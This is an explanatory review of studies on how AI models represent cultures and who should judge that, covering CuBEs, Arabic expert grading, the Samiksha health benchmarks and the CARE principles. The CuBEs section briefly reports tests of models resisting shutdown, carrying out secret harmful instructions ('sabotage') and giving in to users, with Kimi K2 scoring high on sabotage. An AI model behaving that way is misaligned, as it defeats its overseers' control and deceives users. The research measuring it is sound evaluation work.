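Across all ten models, those that gave in more often noticed fewer cultural problems (a correlation of −0.74). Much of this correlation comes from Llama and Mistral, which did badly on both measures. Among the seven models with private weights, the correlation was −0.27 and not statistically significant. With only seven models, a correlation would need to be about −0.75 to be significant, so the two abilities could still be related. But Gemini and Grok show that one score is a poor guide to the other, and Choi and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting both.

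### The same misbehaviour in 12 countries

Developers also test models for habits such as flattery or political bias, usually without saying where the user lives. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) adds the user's country to such tests. It adapts Bloom, an automated system from Anthropic in which language models write a scenario, play the user and rate how strongly a behaviour appears on a scale from 1 to 10. The study covers 13 models and 12 countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, India and the United States, with scenarios about work, health and family. All conversations are in English.

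The six behaviours are political bias, implicit stereotyping, encouraging a user's delusions, resisting shutdown, favouring the model's own work when judging, and carrying out secret harmful instructions ("sabotage").

| Model and behaviour | Score with no country | Average over 12 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, political bias | 8.78 | 2.72 |
| Kimi K2, sabotage | 4.67 | 8.31 |
| GPT-4o, implicit stereotyping | 2.89 | 5.45 |
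| GPT-5.4, political bias | 3.89 | 3.91 |

The test without a country found strong political bias in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the average across countries suggested almost none. Ayad and colleagues count nine combinations of model and behaviour in which the test without a country and the test for at least one country gave opposite results. However, each country's score comes from about nine conversations, so one or two of the 12 scores may deviate by chance.

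The large gaps are also unusual. Half of the 78 combinations had a gap of about 0.55 points or less between the general score and the average over countries. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for 14 of the combinations, compared with about four expected by chance alone. Adding a country clearly matters for some models and behaviours, but the study does not show that general tests are usually misleading.

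The cause of the large gaps is also unclear, because adding a country changed the scenarios. The general tests of political bias dealt with American conservatives and progressives, while those set outside the West brought in religion and colonial history. Eleven of the 13 models showed less political bias on average in the country scenarios. They may be more biased about American politics, or the judge may be better at spotting that kind of bias. A stricter test would keep the dispute and dialogue the same and change only where the user lives.

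Ayad and colleagues argue that judges without cultural information miss these shifts, and that even the best judges understate differences between countries. Their main evidence is a set of short dialogues, adapted to each country and labelled by five people from that country. In one, an AI helps a Filipino user record a child's symptoms and a visit that the user blames for *usog*, an illness supposedly caused by a stranger's attention. The labellers had to decide whether such help endorses the belief. In all 12 countries, most labellers were lenient about cases like this, but those in Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines were stricter than the rest about stereotypes. The majority answer was the same in every country for only one of the 11 questions behind the dialogues.

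The study does not report the most direct test, in which one judge scores the same conversations with and without cultural information. The labels are also a weak standard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among people from the same country ranged from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. The judges matched the majority best where people agreed with one another. When five French people disagree about whether an AI has misbehaved, a judge that departs from their majority may match some of their views better than the majority does.

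## Who should judge whether a culture is well represented?

Three kinds of judge have assessed how models represent a culture: members of the culture, subject experts and other language models. For Tolu's wedding budget, a researcher could ask families in Ibadan, who would notice if the plan would embarrass them; a scholar of Yoruba ceremonies, who could spot an invented custom; or GPT-5.4, which could mark ten thousand budgets overnight. Some people are both members and experts, such as a Yoruba wedding planner.

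### What members of a culture notice

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge pictures of their own cultures. The 37 participants came from Sri Lanka (11), Pakistan (11) and India (15). Local research partners recruited them and advised on which social differences mattered in each country.

Each participant wrote prompts for an image generator, such as one for Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented on the results individually. The participants then met in groups for about four hours to discuss the images and try new prompts. The researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined. They drew five criteria from the comments and discussions. These are shown here with hypothetical equivalents for text.

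| Criterion | Example from the workshops | Possible equivalent in advice on a Yoruba wedding |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The generator could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower properly | A wrong definition of *aso ebi* |
| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, showed no beaches | A budget without the cloth |
| Specificity | Women in a picture of Pakistan wore clothes that looked Arab | A plan for an "African wedding" that would suit Accra equally well |
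| Coherence | People went boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship | The two families first meet at the reception |
| Connotation | All the Pakistani men had beards, which suggested a Western stereotype | The families' talks sound like haggling over a bride |

Standard metrics mainly measure incorrectness, and counts of countries or cities reveal some omissions. Problems of coherence and connotation are harder to measure because they can occur even when every object in a picture is accurate. One image showed women in jewellery at a press club, looking as if they were on a picnic. A Pakistani participant objected that women go there to protest. Some participants could say only that an image had the wrong "vibe", so a written checklist would probably have missed their objection.

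The researchers do not settle how the method should work for text. A picture has to show particular clothes, but a chatbot can write "in some families" to avoid presenting one custom as universal. A chatbot also answers a request, so a judge has to consider whether the reply helps, which the workshops did not examine. The five criteria are a good starting list, but only workshops on text could show whether readers judge it by other criteria too.

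Outsiders may miss such faults. Research by Hall and colleagues, cited in the health study described below, found that people from outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotypical pictures of it as representative.

### What people say matters to them

Members of a culture can also set the standard before anyone sees a model's output. In April 2026, MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues used answers from an earlier survey that asked people which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers from nine countries into categories such as architecture, food and customs. The researchers then collected 425 descriptions of each country's culture from each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and recorded which categories each description mentioned.

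On average, architecture and physical spaces made up 45% of the labels on people's answers, customs 14%, and food and values about 7% each. The shares varied considerably by country, with food accounting for 14% of the French labels and 1% of the Indian ones. The models' answers were spread far more evenly across topics. GPT-4o and Claude also matched people's priorities less well for countries culturally further from the United States, but Gemini showed no such trend.

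The abstract's conclusion that models neglect people's "deep-seated social and value-based priorities" fits poorly with the survey answers, in which buildings and places outnumbered values by more than six to one. The survey question mentioned artifacts first, which may have prompted people to name monuments. Sorting the answers into categories also removed meaning. One German wrote only "Berlin wall", which Gemini filed under architecture, although the writer may have been thinking of a divided country.

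The three models' errors correlated with one another at about 0.97, which the researchers attribute to a shared bias in training. Much of this correlation could come from how they calculate an error, which is the model's share for a category minus the people's share. A model that mentions all 11 categories in every description gives each 9%, so its error is about −36 points for architecture and +2 for food. Any two models that write encyclopedic answers will therefore have nearly the same errors.

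Length also affects the comparison. Even if a model mentioned architecture in every description, architecture's share could reach 45% only if the descriptions covered about two categories on average. That is normal for a one-line survey reply, but a long description would probably cover more. The comparison would be fairer if the models were asked the survey question with a similar length limit. The survey included Nigeria and Cameroon, but this analysis covered no African country.

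### Can a model replace an expert?

Experts are scarce and expensive, so developers would like models to grade answers instead. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with native-speaking experts on 103 prompts, 70 in Egyptian Arabic and 33 in Iraqi Arabic. The experts graded 302 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Meta's Muse Spark. No judge graded a model from its own company.

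One prompt asks what Iraqis call the 25,000- and 10,000-dinar banknotes. The informal names mean "red" and "green", after the notes' colours. Under the expert's criteria, a perfect answer earned 37 points, including 10 for each name. Muse Spark earned no points and lost 26 for errors such as a made-up name for another note, so its score was −26/37, or −70%.

The table gives the average distance between each judge's score and the expert's, in percentage points. The last column gives the average signed difference, so a positive figure means the judge was too generous on average.

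| Judge | All prompts | Cultural prompts | Language prompts | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 8.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.6 | 12.0 | 9.2 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 10.0 | +6.1 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.4 | 13.3 | 11.5 | +6.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 13.0 | 15.4 | 10.6 | +2.0 |

If a judge disagreed with the expert about a single 4-point criterion on the banknote question, their scores would differ by 11 percentage points. By that measure the agreement is close, and it is close enough to tell apart the three models, which the experts scored at 62%, 38% and 6% on average.

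However, the judge received a list of the errors the expert had found in each answer, though not the expert's verdicts. A judge that marked every listed error as present, without reading the answer, would have agreed with the expert on all of them. The study therefore shows that models can apply an expert's findings fairly well, but not that they would have found the errors themselves, which is most of what a developer would pay an expert to do.

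All five judges did worse on cultural prompts than on language prompts. Abdoli and colleagues attribute this to criteria that depend on a native speaker's unstated knowledge, but leave the criterion-by-criterion analysis to later work. Their employer, Perle AI, supplied the experts from its own network, and only one expert graded each answer.

Agreement was much weaker in a study where the judges had only broad criteria. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) had Indian chatbot users rate answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M rated the same answers. The models' scores correlated at 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's. People marked answers down for missing information and subtle errors that the models overlooked.

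The model judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, so their scores varied too little to correlate strongly with human ratings. Disagreement among the human raters would also lower the highest correlation possible. Even so, with a correlation of 0.13, a model's score is a poor guide to what a person would think of a particular answer. The model judges still agreed with people that Llama 3.1 405B was the weakest of the three models tested, though GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first and people ranked Qwen3 first. The Arabic results do not show that model judges have since improved, because the two studies gave them different tasks and measured agreement differently.

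### When communities write the test

In the last two studies, people from the culture wrote the questions as well as marking the answers. The Indian study was the pilot for Samiksha, a project of the Collective Intelligence Project (a non-profit that works on public participation in AI), Microsoft Research India and the data company Karya. It began with interviews at five civil-society organisations that work on health, which described what people ask, what a good answer looks like and where chatbots fail. The researchers drew eight topics and a catch-all category from the interviews, and 15 paid workers wrote 810 questions on them in their own languages.

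Like Tolu's questions, and unlike those in a medical exam, these involve relatives as well as facts. One asks how to switch gynaecologists without awkwardness, because the current one tells the patient's mother everything. Another comes from a family whose older women want a newborn breastfed at once, but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives an example of how local knowledge helps in judging a chatbot's replies. A woman writes in mixed Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She does not want him jailed and asks how she can be safe. The chatbot replies in English with the relevant section of the law. This reply is accurate and could pass an ordinary benchmark. But a reply informed by a helpline counsellor would offer a confidential number she can call at any hour, and one informed by legal groups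 would explain that a court can order her husband not to harm her without sending him to prison.

In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues then extended the method to 23,785 questions in 11 languages, on health, law, education and finance, with about 150,000 human assessments. Raters also judged whether an answer showed an understanding of their local context, and could decline questions that nobody there would ask. The models differed more on local knowledge than on any other criterion. Some answers in Bengali recommended payment apps from Bangladesh to users in India. The researchers also used model judges, but warned that a model given only the question and the answer cannot meaningfully assess cultural relevance.

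The organisers still influence such a test. An example question about snakebite led several workers to write about rat bites. The health organisations wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, but the test allowed only one reply, so the pilot's criteria did not include this. Invented questions also tended to be less urgent than real ones. The researchers had real questions from a chatbot's records but excluded them from the evaluation because many made little sense outside the original conversation.

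Smaller groups can use ready-made tools. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes Weval, a platform where people without technical training can write tests. Sri Lankan organisations helped test models on practical questions before the 2025 local elections, and most models gave generic answers, often even when the prompt supplied local details. *MonitrLLM* (2026) offers a browser extension and a server that a community can run itself. The community can also adapt the report forms to its own idea of success.

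### Indigenous knowledge and the CARE principles

A community may also want to control what happens to its knowledge after a test. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) for data about Indigenous peoples, including their knowledge. They complement the earlier FAIR principles, which are guidelines for scientists on making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but do not cover who should benefit or decide.

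Suppose Mi'kmaw elders helped write a test about eels and the ceremonies connected with them. Collective benefit means that the Mi'kmaq should gain something from the test beyond fees for a few participants, such as a better tool in their own language. Authority to control means that they decide whether the test should exist and who may use it. Responsibility requires the researchers to show how their work supports the community. Ethics means that the community's own view of harm counts, including harm from later uses of the test.

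A community's authority to control its knowledge conflicts with the usual practice of publishing a benchmark so that others can check the results. Once the questions are public, developers can train models on them and the community cannot withdraw them. The community could instead keep the questions on its own server and release only the scores. This would make the test harder for outsiders to verify, but protecting the knowledge may justify that.

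The principles can also change what counts as a right answer. Only certain people are supposed to know about some ceremonies. A model that described one accurately would score well on a knowledge test, but the community might give full marks to a model that declined and suggested asking an elder. A researcher who wrote the answer key without the community could therefore train models to disclose what they should leave out.

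### Who speaks for a group, and who gets paid

Evaluators who consult a community must still decide whom to ask. The 15 workers in the Samiksha pilot were aged 19 to 36, all used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school. They could judge whether an answer read naturally, but were less likely to know what a 70-year-old villager who had never used a chatbot would think of it. The civil-society organisations broadened the range of views, though they said their observations could not replace those of users.

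Even a varied group of judges has gaps in its knowledge. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant described ten days of celebrations in Skardu for Nauroz, the new year festival, with contests to see whose egg breaks first. Another had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. Status also affects what judges want to see. One participant said officials would want flattering pictures of Pakistan, while the group wanted stray cats and electricity poles. Researchers should therefore report more about the judges than their nationality.

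Pay is another difficulty. The pilot's workers received 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation, so all 810 questions cost 8,100 rupees, or less than $100. Training, coordination and the researchers' time probably cost far more. The workers also had to record a spoken explanation of all four ratings for each answer, which they found slow and difficult. The larger study kept only the explanation of the local relevance rating.

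The five organisations were not paid for their interviews. Hamna and colleagues wrote that they would develop a way to pay such groups as the work grew, but the 14 organisations in the larger study were also unpaid. Seven of the 14 already ran chatbots and could use the results, so some may have taken part gladly. But if advice is unpaid, groups with spare staff will give more of it, and the poorest communities may have the least say.

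### Keeping disagreement, and comparing communities

Researchers often average ratings, which can hide disagreement between raters. In the Samiksha data, one rater gave an answer about home loans high marks for trust and local relevance, and another gave it low marks. The same three models came top whichever set of ratings Bhat and colleagues used, but a ranking based on thousands of answers can be stable even when people disagree about many of them. Using models as judges doesn't remove the problem, since the judges in CuBEs matched the majority best where people agreed.

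The best response depends on why people disagree. Sometimes a conversation helps because one of them lacks information, as with Nauroz, but sometimes they want different things. One Pakistani participant thought pictures of women should show the traditional clothes that most women wear. Another objected that every picture showed the same culture, and suggested that one in four could show a woman from a modern society. They might have agreed on a set of four pictures, though neither could have settled the matter by rating a single one. Researchers could likewise show people several of a chatbot's wedding stories at once and ask whether the collection is fair.

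When a dispute remains, researchers can publish the spread of ratings and the reasons for them, as Hershcovich and colleagues plan to do with readings of literature. The civil-society organisations in the Samiksha pilot disagreed about whether a health answer should be reassuring, even if slightly optimistic, or complete and supported by references. The researchers combined the organisations' advice into one set of criteria. Separate scores for reassurance and completeness would have let each organisation choose a model for its own users. Confident speakers can also sway the rest of a group discussion. Asking participants for their own comments first, as Qadri and colleagues did, preserves a record of what each person thought.

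The way raters are asked to judge answers can change the result, even within one community. Of the 14 models that people rated in the larger Samiksha study, GPT-5 came last when raters scored each answer separately and second when they chose between two answers. Its answers were long and often too general for India. Raters have more faults to mark in a long answer, but may still prefer it to a shorter one.

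Comparing communities is harder still, because people may apply different standards. In the Arabic study, Iraqi experts recorded terms or customs attributed to the wrong culture about 117 times as often per answer as Egyptian experts did. For invented facts, which are less a matter of judgement, the ratio was only 1.7. Abdoli and colleagues suspect that the Egyptian experts were more lenient and propose having both groups grade some of the same answers.

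Until someone does that, comparing models within a community is safer than comparing communities. On cultural prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 67% from the Egyptian experts and 17% from the Iraqi ones, while Grok 4.3 averaged 19% and −9%. Both groups rated Gemini well above Grok. It is unclear whether Gemini represents Egypt better than Iraq, because the 50-point gap between its scores could come from the model, the prompts or the experts who marked the answers.
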